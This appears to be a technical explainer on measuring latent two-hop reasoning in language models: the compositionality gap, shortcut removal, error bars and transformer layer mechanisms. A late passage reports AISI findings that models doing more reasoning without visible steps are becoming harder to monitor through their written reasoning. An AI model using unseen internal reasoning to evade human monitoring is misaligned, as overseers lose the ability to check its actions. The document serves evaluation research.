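*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) made the item-level comparison for questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" Some models correctly answered 97% of the single-fact questions about a test group of people. Even when a model could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, it almost always failed the combined question.

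Overall accuracy is a good substitute only when a model states nearly all the facts correctly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested the single facts separately and found that Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of them right. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the combined questions correctly. Without written reasoning, it did worse than the older Opus 4, which scored 31% on the two-hop questions. Missing facts can explain very little of this drop.

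### Correcting for guesses

Some of the 180 right answers may be lucky guesses. Suppose the model works out a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest, and that a share *g* of its guesses are right. The success rate that the tester observes is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. Solving for *s* gives

corrected success = (observed success − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

In the invented example, the observed success rate is 60%. If the guessing rate is 10%, the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 56%, and the gap rises from 40% to about 44%.

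With multiple choice, the number of options gives the guessing rate. If that number varies, the tester can correct for guessing on each question separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, does this. Open questions have no fixed guessing rate, but one estimate is the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Greenblatt tried to keep that score below 5% by choosing questions with many possible answers.

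The correction assumes that a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, which is often wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop questions and found that their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model might answer "Denmark". Such a model isn't guessing a capital, so the correction would remove successes that were not luck. It is best to report the gap both with and without the correction.

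### How the strictness of the test changes the gap

Suppose the tester in the invented example requires the model to state both facts correctly in every rewording. Only 200 items remain, and the model answers the two-hop question correctly for 150 of them. The gap falls from 40% to 25%, even though the model's answers have not changed.

The stricter test removed 100 items on which the model got only 30% of the two-hop questions right. It could state both facts for those items, but not reliably, which may be one reason it failed to use them. The facts that pass a strict test may also be more famous, and so easier to use for reasons other than reliable recall.

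The 25% is how often the model fails to use facts it can state regardless of how the question is worded. The 40% is closer to the failure rate a user would see after asking for each fact once and getting the right answer. Neither figure is the true gap. A report that gives only one of them should specify exactly what the model had to do to pass, or readers may mistake a difference between tests for a difference between models.

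Making the two-hop test stricter widens the measured gap between the facts a model states and the facts it uses. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Google's small Gemma-3-1B stated all the component facts correctly. It answered 11 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly in each of two wordings, a gap of 45%. Only nine questions were answered correctly in both wordings, so requiring both raises the gap to 55%.

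Grading errors on either the direct or the two-hop answers can distort the measured gap. If exact matching wrongly rejects direct answers, those items drop out of the calculation, and the gap may rise or fall depending on which items they are. If it wrongly rejects 30 of the 180 correct two-hop answers in the invented example, the gap rises from 40% to 50%.

### Reporting uncertainty

The 400 items are only a sample of the questions the tester could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent questions:

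standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. Here *n* is the number of items that passed the direct questions, not the original 400. With 180 right out of 300, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the gap is 40%, with an interval of about 34% to 46%. With 150 right out of 200, the gap is 25%, with an interval of 19% to 31%. If the tester corrects for guessing and treats the guessing rate as known, the interval widens slightly because the correction divides by 0.9.

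This formula usually gives intervals that are far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester could be sure the model would never fail. A Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from about 84% to 100%.

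Ten items about Tesla's age provide less information than ten items about different people, because one mistake about his age could make all ten answers wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups of related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on widely used tests. Several wordings of one question are also a group of this kind, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of treating each wording as a separate result.

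The same method, known as bootstrapping, suits the compositionality gap well. The tester draws 400 items at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers for each item together. They then reapply the test for stating a fact and recalculate the gap. They repeat the whole process, including the draw, at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If several items share a fact, the tester should draw them as a group. The method accounts for how the number of items that pass the test would vary from sample to sample. It can also give an interval for the difference between the 40% and 25% figures, which the tester can't treat as independent because the 200 items are part of the 300.

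Miller recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. But a model that states more obscure facts correctly has more items counted in its gap, and those items may be harder. The tester should therefore also compare the models on the items where both state the facts correctly.

### When both answers are false

The compositionality gap leaves out every item on which the model gets a component fact wrong, but the model may still be consistent on those items. Suppose a tester asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. If the model says that Tesla died at 87 and then answers "francium", both answers are false but they agree. If it says 87 and then answers "radon", the two-hop answer is right but doesn't fit the age it stated. A tester has to score agreement separately from correctness to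 learn whether a model uses what it states, true or false.

One way to do this is to put the model's own answer into the rest of the question. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking for the running time of the best film of 2022. The tester asks the model which film was best, asks for the running time of that film by name, and compares the result with the answer to the original question. Similarly, if the original question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a model that says he died at 87 would be asked "Which element has atomic number 87?" in a new conversation. Checking the original answer against this reply, instead of the periodic table, also allows for the model's mistakes about the elements.

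Chen and colleagues' formal definition counts a model as inconsistent if its intermediate answer is wrong but its final answers to the original question and to the version with the intermediate answer substituted in match, because the two questions then mean different things. This makes sense for a test of valid reasoning, but in a comparison of stated and used facts, the match is evidence that the model relied on the false fact it stated.

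The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the answers could match by chance. There are 118 known elements, so two wrong answers that both name francium are unlikely to be a coincidence, unless francium is the model's most common guess. Two yes-or-no answers will match half the time if the model guesses yes and no equally often. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) therefore applies the guessing correction to agreement as well. If a model's answers agree 70% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, the corrected figure is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 40%.

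Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, scored agreement and correctness separately on 1,433 questions that require several facts. They compared a model's direct answer with the one it reached when they asked the component questions one at a time, passing each answer to the next question. Even among the most accurate models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement on one difficult set of questions reached only 59.7%. For these models, disagreement was a strong sign that the direct answer was wrong.

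A high rate of agreement doesn't show that a model is reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as an example of a concept, and later to judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more mistakes from a set of medical errors that doctors had confirmed. Other differences between the models might explain this, but a model can be consistent by using the same false fact every time.

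## Writing two-hop questions that cannot be answered by a shortcut

A model can get a two-hop question right by taking a *shortcut* instead of combining the two facts. It may have memorised a link between the person in the question and the answer, or it may give the most common answer to questions of that kind. The guessing correction deals with luck spread evenly over a test, but a shortcut helps with particular questions, so testers have to find and remove those questions.

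### The first test of the compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022 and measured it with Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 questions. Each question asks for a fact about the country or year of a famous person's birth, such as the country's capital or that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. Balesni and colleagues describe the gap as significant across multiple models. Zhang and colleagues note that later studies found that models' failures to combine facts vary by subject and setting.

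Press and colleagues tried to write questions that were unlikely to appear in training text, but they relied on assumptions about what that text contained. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) checked such assumptions in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by searching Dolma, a public collection of about 4.4 billion documents, for any document that mentioned both the person and the answer. They found one for 85.3% of the questions. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of someone's birth country and about 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu.

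A shared document doesn't prove that a model used the association, but it means a right answer no longer shows that the model took two steps. Shortcuts mostly add right answers, so the gap that Press and colleagues measured was probably smaller than the true one.

### How a shortcut gives the right answer

Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actor Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Games that year. A model might answer correctly in several ways without recalling 1984.

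The model might rely on a link between the first and last entities. Johansson is American, so many texts mention her and the United States together, and her name alone makes "United States" a likely answer. The model might instead choose an answer because it is common. The United States comes up often as a host country, so a model that always named it would sometimes be right, whoever the question was about.

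The wording of a question can also give away the answer to the first hop. In a question about the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, the university's name gives away the country. Stock phrases can have the same effect. "The 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to a one-hop question than a two-hop one.

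Publishing a question can also create a shortcut, because models trained afterwards may have seen it with its answer in their training data. Greenblatt published the question about Tesla's age and the element with that atomic number as an example in a January 2026 post, so a tester should now choose a different inventor.

### Yang and colleagues' method

Yang and colleagues removed shortcuts in two stages. The first four steps below select the questions, and the last three check each model's answers.

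1. Choose facts that are well known separately but seldom appear in combination. The bridge entity should have many possible values, with many first entities sharing each one. The final answer needs a fair number of possible values too, which rules out blood types.
2. Remove questions with another obvious connection between the first entity and the answer. The researchers dropped a question about the host country of an event in someone's birth year if the person was also born in that country. The Johansson question fails this check.
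3. Remove bridges that a name gives away. Where the bridge was a country, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess it from the name of the person or university. They dropped the question if either model succeeded. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, stayed in.
4. Search training text for documents that mention both the first entity and the answer, under any of their known names. Most developers keep their training text private, so the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead. A single match was enough to remove a question.
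5. Ask the model for each fact separately, and keep only the questions for which it gets both right.
6. Ask the two-hop question again with information missing. One version says only "the year the person was born", and another says only "the year". If the model gets the full question right and also gets either of these right, drop the question.
7. Read the two-hop answers. Drop a right answer if the model wrote the bridge entity first or listed several candidates.

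The researchers began with about 100,000 candidate questions, and about 32,000 remained after the search. Most of those had a year as the bridge, so the researchers discarded many of the year questions, which left 7,232 questions in total.

Two of their examples show why the sixth step matters. Turid Balke was born in 1921, and Albert Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics. A model asked who won the physics prize in Balke's birth year answered "Albert Einstein", but it gave the same answer when the question named no person and no year. Ryan Cayabyab was born in 1954, when Linus Pauling won the chemistry prize. The model answered "Linus Pauling" to the full question but "Richard Kuhn" when the prompt said only "the year", so its answer to the full question depended on Cayabyab.

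The sixth step can make the score too low, because it removes only right answers. Suppose a model states both facts for 100 questions and gets 30 of the two-hop questions right, including 10 that it also gets right with the person removed. Yang and colleagues' method would drop those 10 and give a score of 20/90, or 22%. If the model had combined the facts in all 30 cases, the true figure would be 30%.

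### What was left after removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and found that the results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.6%. When the bridge was a year, they scored 5.7% and 6.7%. Too few questions with a city or a university as the bridge remained to give a reliable result.

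The overall scores, 7.6% for GPT-4o and 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly reflect the mix of questions. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 had a year as the bridge and only 166 had a country. With an equal mix, both models would have scored about 45%. An overall score for latent two-hop reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without the score for each type of bridge. Balesni and colleagues found similar unevenness when they tested 19 models on real-world facts. Many models scored zero on most categories of question when they had to answer immediately.

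The high score for countries might mean that some shortcuts survived. To check, Yang and colleagues also searched Google for pages that mentioned both the first entity and the answer, and removed any question for which they found one. Enough questions remained to score only five models, and their scores fell by an average of 3% of their original value. An undetected link between the first entity and the answer is therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' success.

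For the small model OLMo 7B, the researchers could search its exact training text. They found 110 questions for which the model learned both facts at some point, the first entity and the answer never appeared together in the training text, and the model did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage of training, and in 12 of those cases it began to do so only after learning both single facts. The numbers are small, but the evidence is unusually clean because it doesn't depend on an estimate of what the training text contained.

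The researchers also built a second set with almost the same mix of questions but none of the safeguards, and scored it without the last two steps. Scores on that set were about three times as high, so most of the apparent success there came from questions that careful testing would have excluded.

Larger models did only slightly better. On questions where both models in a pair knew the individual facts, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Writing out the reasoning steps helped far more. GPT-4o reached 92.8% that way, so the main obstacle was neither missing facts nor the wording of the questions. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" didn't help.

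### Teaching a model invented facts

Searching public documents cannot rule out every shortcut in a commercial model's training text, because that text is private. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts, which consisted of 693 couples and a city of birth for one partner in each. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

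The researchers finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts about every couple, with each question and answer in 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning. The researchers kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 couples out of training and used them as the test.

After this training, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they could not.

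Several controls strengthen the evidence for this failure. For the two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the software allowed only valid answers, so bad formatting couldn't hide a correct answer. The researchers also checked whether these models gave the right city a higher probability even when it wasn't their top choice. Its probability was about as low as that of cities taken at random from other test questions. The researchers then tried two ways of changing how Llama stored or processed the facts during training, and neither helped.

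When Llama learned about Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace from the same training document, it did answer some of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. Adding a few personal details between the two facts, such as the couple's heights and love of climbing, made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although Llama still gave the right city a higher probability than a random one.

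The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that when "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, the model can learn to connect them directly. Yang and colleagues tried to remove this link between the first and last entities. The experiment shows that facts appearing close together can easily lead to right answers, but not whether the model used Hay to reach them.

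### One invented fact and one natural fact

Balesni and colleagues got their clearest positive result by combining an invented fact with one the model had learned in pretraining. They taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no training text could have linked him to Nadia.

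They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each. The model stated the invented facts correctly more than 99% of the time and the natural ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. If it knew the natural fact for every question it got right, it combined the two facts in about 31% of the cases where it knew both.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that shortcuts can't explain this result. That seems right for programming languages, but in another of their examples Nadia Virtanen was born in Finland, and a model might guess the country because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Questions about invented people therefore need the same name check that Yang and colleagues used for real people.

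It is still unclear why one natural fact makes such a difference. In early experiments, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the use of rewordings did not explain it. The difference matters to testers because it means the failure with two invented facts did not show a general inability to combine facts.

### Greenblatt's questions and the effect of filler

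In January 2026, Greenblatt returned to natural facts and built longer chains from them. Most chains start with a question whose answer is a number, such as someone's age at death, the atomic number of an element or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The next step uses that number to identify something else, such as the 35th state to join the union or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus the number. A third step might ask for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

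Joining unrelated subjects this way makes the first entity and the answer unlikely to appear together. Few documents, for example, would connect the age at which Tupac Shakur died with the Miss America competition. Greenblatt applied the 5% limit on guessing to the intermediate answers as well as the final one, but didn't search training text as Yang and colleagues did. No chain used the same kind of step twice, which excluded questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the atomic number of oxygen?"

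The models had to answer immediately. Some prompts also included filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 written out after the question. Filler contains no relevant facts, but the network does more computation as it processes the extra text. Greenblatt found that the filler made a large difference.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
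| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

A model working on a real task usually has plenty of text in its context, and some of it might serve the same purpose as filler. A score measured without filler could therefore underestimate what the model can do in practice, so it is best to report scores both with and without filler.

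Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its written reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of each reply to discourage reasoning, and marked an answer wrong if the software returned any reasoning with it. The model might still have reasoned in text that the software didn't return. Greenblatt put the chance that this had led to a significant overestimate at slightly under 10%. The model's poor score on four-hop questions is some evidence against hidden reasoning, which should have helped there too.

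The choice of facts also affected the scores. On a set of more familiar facts, Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The gap between two models can be much smaller on one reasonable set of facts than on another.

A question that adds two facts together should not count as a two-hop question, because the model can look up each fact independently. Greenblatt also tested questions of this kind, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got that sum right on all 128 attempts. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, Opus 4.5 failed every time, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it.

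### Results from later in 2026

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models in October with their written reasoning turned off. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested each model only on chains whose facts it could all state. Large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. On questions with four or more hops, none scored above 12%.

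They guarded against shortcuts less strictly than Yang and colleagues did. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in it, or if one entity's name contained the name of a later entity. Two entities can pass this check and still appear together in thousands of documents. For example, one question asks when the director of *Jaws* was born, and articles could easily mention both the film and Steven Spielberg's year of birth. Some of the two-hop successes may therefore come from memorised links.

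When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, the same models answered every two-hop question correctly. The researchers used invented names to keep the models from relying on memory, and added 16 decoy chains to keep them from picking the only plausible name. These models can therefore take two steps without writing out their reasoning, but they have much more trouble when both facts have to come from memory.

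In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on a broader kind of reasoning without visible steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this is a practical concern because people often have one AI system check another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

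One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong maths competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

We can't convert 40 minutes of maths into a number of hops, because a hard problem may need many steps but few recalled facts. But a model of this strength can evidently carry out long calculations internally, so if it fails a two-hop question, the difficulty probably lies in the particular facts or in how the model retrieves them.

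### Right answers without the first fact

Sometimes a model answers a two-hop question correctly but gets the first fact wrong when asked for it directly. The compositionality gap leaves these items out, but they are a warning that the model may also answer other two-hop questions without using the first fact, even when it knows that fact.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on questions that required combining two documents in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* One question asked which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, where the bridge entity is Shirley Temple. Among the questions the model answered correctly when everything was in English, it had failed to identify the bridge but answered the second-hop question correctly in 7% of cases. The figure was 33% when the questions were in Chinese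 and at least one document was in another language.

Meng and colleagues had already removed every question that the models could answer from only one of the documents, so the model is unlikely to have ignored the first document and found the answer in the second. They also deleted parts of the text to see how far the probability of the right answer fell, and the first document accounted for at least a third of the effect. Adding other documents on similar topics sharply reduced the number of right answers. The model seems to have used something in the first document that it couldn't state when asked.

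Some of these cases may also occur because the model knows the bridge but fails the direct question for another reason. Gemma sometimes answered two-hop questions in the wrong language when the documents were in several languages, and doing the same on the direct question could make it seem not to know the bridge. Before calling such a case a shortcut, a tester should reword the direct question and check the grading. If the model still gets the bridge wrong, the tester can change the first fact in the document to see whether the final answer depends on it.

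### Choosing between natural and invented facts

Natural facts are better for testing whether a model uses what it states, because users will rely on them. However, a right answer always leaves some doubt about whether the model took a shortcut. Strict filtering reduces this doubt but also changes the mix of questions. Yang and colleagues' search removed nearly all the country questions, the ones models could answer, and left mostly year questions, which they couldn't.

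If a model combines two facts that it learned separately through finetuning, its success is convincing evidence of two-hop reasoning, because it can't have read the combination anywhere. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't reason this way, because it may still combine natural facts well. A tester who used only Balesni and colleagues' invented couples would have concluded that Llama 3 8B couldn't do two-hop reasoning at all, but the experiment with programming languages shows that it can.

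Pairing one invented fact with one natural fact is a good compromise for testing whether a model can do two-hop reasoning. It is less suitable for estimating how often the model uses its ordinary knowledge, since the first fact is always new. It also requires finetuning, which many testers can't do with a commercial model.

Putting the facts in the prompt is easier, but it also allows shortcuts. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that three recent models had answered correctly from supplied documents and removed the evidence for one step at a time. On three widely used sets of multi-hop questions, this prevented a right answer only 16.6% to 27.4% of the time. Removing a similar amount of background text had almost no effect on accuracy, so the models did use the evidence to some extent.

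Not all of these low figures reflect shortcuts. A model may remember the missing fact and combine it with the remaining evidence, which is still two-hop reasoning. But the tester then can't conclude that the model used the fact in the prompt.

Tao and colleagues rewrote one of the three sets to block these shortcuts. They replaced real names with invented ones and added a complete chain of distracting facts for each step. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is in Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in West Museum. A model asked where the son's manuscript is can't answer just by finding a museum in the text. After the rewrite, removing the evidence for one step prevented a right answer 94.4% of the time, up from 27.4%. The questions were still answerable, as the models got between 68.5% and 83.5% of them right when all the evidence was present.

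False trails also help show where a model went wrong. A model that answers "West Museum", for example, has probably followed the nephew instead of the son. About two-thirds of the models' wrong answers to the complete questions exactly matched the answer at the end of a false trail.

### A checklist for a two-hop item

A two-hop item made from natural facts is ready to use if it passes these checks:

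- Each fact has one accepted answer that won't change over time, and the model states both facts correctly when asked directly.
- The question doesn't name the bridge entity, and another model can't guess the bridge from the first entity's name.
- The first entity has no other well-known connection to the answer, such as a birthplace that is also the host country.
- A search of the largest available text collections finds no document that mentions both the first entity and the answer, under any of their usual names.
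- Always giving the most common answer to this type of question would score below 5%. If the item has to be multiple choice, add options, as *Physics of Language Models* did by using three birth years instead of two.
- The model gets the question wrong when the tester removes the first entity or the description of the bridge.
- Replacing the first entity with one that has a different bridge changes the model's answer to the one that the new bridge requires.
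- The model gets the question right when it can write out its reasoning. If it can't, the question may be unclear.
- In the test without written reasoning, the reply contains only the final answer, with no bridge entity and no list of candidates.
- The question and its answer have not appeared online together, and the tester keeps them private.
- The record for the item includes the type of bridge entity and any filler or repetition in the prompt.

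## How a transformer combines two facts and where this fails

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. To answer a two-hop question immediately, a transformer must find the first fact and then the second as it processes the question through those layers. A model can therefore store both facts and still fail to combine them, because it needs the second fact at a layer where it can't look it up.

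### Layers and hidden states

The network turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, which every layer then revises. A *hidden state* is the list for one token after one layer. Each layer first uses a process called attention to copy information from earlier tokens, then transforms each token's list separately. Much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen in this second step. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

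Within one pass, information can move from earlier tokens to later ones and up through the layers, but never back down. Each layer also has its own weights. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the upper layers therefore can't use a fact stored only in the lower layers.

Take the prompt "The element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death is". On the usual account, the network reaches the answer in three stages:

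1. In the lower layers, it combines "Tesla" with "age at death", and the hidden state at "death" comes to represent 86.
2. In the middle layers, attention copies 86 to the last token, "is".
3. In the upper layers, it uses 86 and "atomic number" to look up radon.

The third stage is harder than answering "Which element has atomic number 86?", where 86 is in the prompt and available from the first layer. In the two-hop question, 86 first appears partway through the network, which then has to get from 86 to radon using only the remaining layers.

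### Evidence for each hop

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops separately in three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They converted the hidden state at the end of the song's title into token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. Then they checked whether the start of Stevie Wonder's name was more likely than when the prompt named "Thriller", which he didn't sing. At the best layer, the bridge entity was more likely in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

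To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the hidden state towards "Stevie Wonder" and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so greater size strengthened the first hop but not the second. Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. These figures may be too low, because the researchers examined one layer at a time and a hop might be spread over several.

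In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) located the hops more precisely in six models. They inserted a hidden state from the question into a second prompt, which led the model to name and describe what the state represented. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at about layer 9 of 32 on average, and the answer at about layer 14. When it could state both facts but answered wrongly, the bridge didn't appear until about layer 12.

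This suggests that the model sometimes works out the bridge too late, when the remaining layers may no longer hold the second fact. But the bridge appeared later in wrong answers for only four of the six models, and for one of those the difference was only 0.2 of a layer. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

### Testing lateness by back-patching

A late bridge might not cause the wrong answer. Both might happen because the question is about someone obscure, for example. Biran and colleagues tested the connection with a method they call back-patching:

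1. Run a prompt that the model gets wrong, and record the hidden state at one token after a later layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, but insert the recorded state at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. Let the network continue from there, and see whether it now answers correctly.

In the Tesla question, researchers might take the hidden state that represents 86 at layer 20 and insert it at layer 8, giving the network another chance to look up element 86. This adds no information to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. If the answer changes to radon, the network probably already stored the fact but computed 86 too late to look it up.

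For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and the researchers found the successful ones only by trying them, so some successes may have been luck. Back-patching also gives the network more layers of computation, so a success doesn't show whether the upper layers lacked the second fact or the network ran out of layers.

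Lateness also doesn't explain every wrong answer. Computing 86 too late wouldn't make a model especially likely to answer "francium", which is easier to explain if the first hop produced 87.

### Networks that learn to combine facts

Researchers can't easily tell which facts were combined in a commercial model's training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about made-up entities. The training data included every fact on its own. It also included two-hop questions that used 95% of the facts, called *paired* facts here. The other 5%, called *solo* facts, never appeared in a combination.

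After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly but had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations of two facts right. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this long delay between memorising examples and generalising from them *grokking*.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. Memorising requires storing every combination of facts separately, while looking facts up in two steps requires at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Training penalised large weights, which gradually favoured the two-step solution because it stores less.

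The network never learned to combine two solo facts, even after 2 million training steps, because storing a second copy of those facts in its upper layers would not have helped it during training.

However, a network trained to compare two entities, for example by age, did generalise to solo facts. It could look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts. A model might therefore use a fact correctly in a comparison but fail to use it as the second hop of a two-hop question.

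### Why the second fact matters more

Wang and colleagues tested only questions in which both facts were paired or both were solo, so their results don't show which solo fact causes the failure. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations, with the first and second facts each either paired or solo. Their data followed the same design, with 38,000 paired facts, 2,000 solo facts and 273,600 two-hop training questions. The table shows accuracy on new two-hop questions for an ordinary eight-layer network and one with the looped design described below.

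| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Paired | 100% | 100% |
| Solo | Paired | Over 80% | 97% |
| Paired | Solo | Near 0% | 97% |
| Solo | Solo | Near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary network could use a solo fact as the first hop, but it could use a fact as the second hop only if that fact had been a second hop in training. It didn't need to have seen the same two facts combined.

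To see why a solo first fact can work, Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state for the bridge entity, which formed at layer 5, with the state for the same entity from a different fact. In the Tesla question, this is like replacing the 86 that the network produces for Tesla with the 86 it produces for someone else who died at that age. If the network still answers "radon", the two versions of 86 are interchangeable.

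Early in training, these swaps usually led to wrong answers. Swaps from paired facts began to work as the network learned to answer new questions made from two paired facts. Swaps from solo facts began to work later, as the network learned to answer questions that started with a solo fact. This timing suggests that the network can start from a solo fact once it represents the bridge the same way regardless of which fact led to it. Replacing the state with random noise made the network less accurate, so the network depended on that state.

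Zhang and colleagues trace the remaining failure, when the second fact is solo, to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When a network learns that element 86 is radon, its lower layers can do the whole lookup, since 86 is in the prompt. "Radon" is already in the hidden state by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive 86 instead of "radon" and have to do the lookup themselves.

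Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers tried to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 with a linear formula. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, which require more computation in the upper layers. In the second, they prevented the last token from receiving information about the entity it needed. Blocking this information in layers 6 to 8 made little difference for single facts but reduced accuracy to nearly zero for two-hop questions.

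The most direct evidence came from training the upper layers to do the missing lookup. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 on the solo facts, supplied as hidden states instead of tokens, and added no two-hop questions about those facts. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions whose second fact was solo. The network had already learned these facts, so it had failed earlier because it couldn't look them up from a hidden state.

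### Looped layers and written reasoning

A looped network passes the text through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their network share weights with the bottom four. If the lower layers can look up element 86, the upper layers can now do it too.

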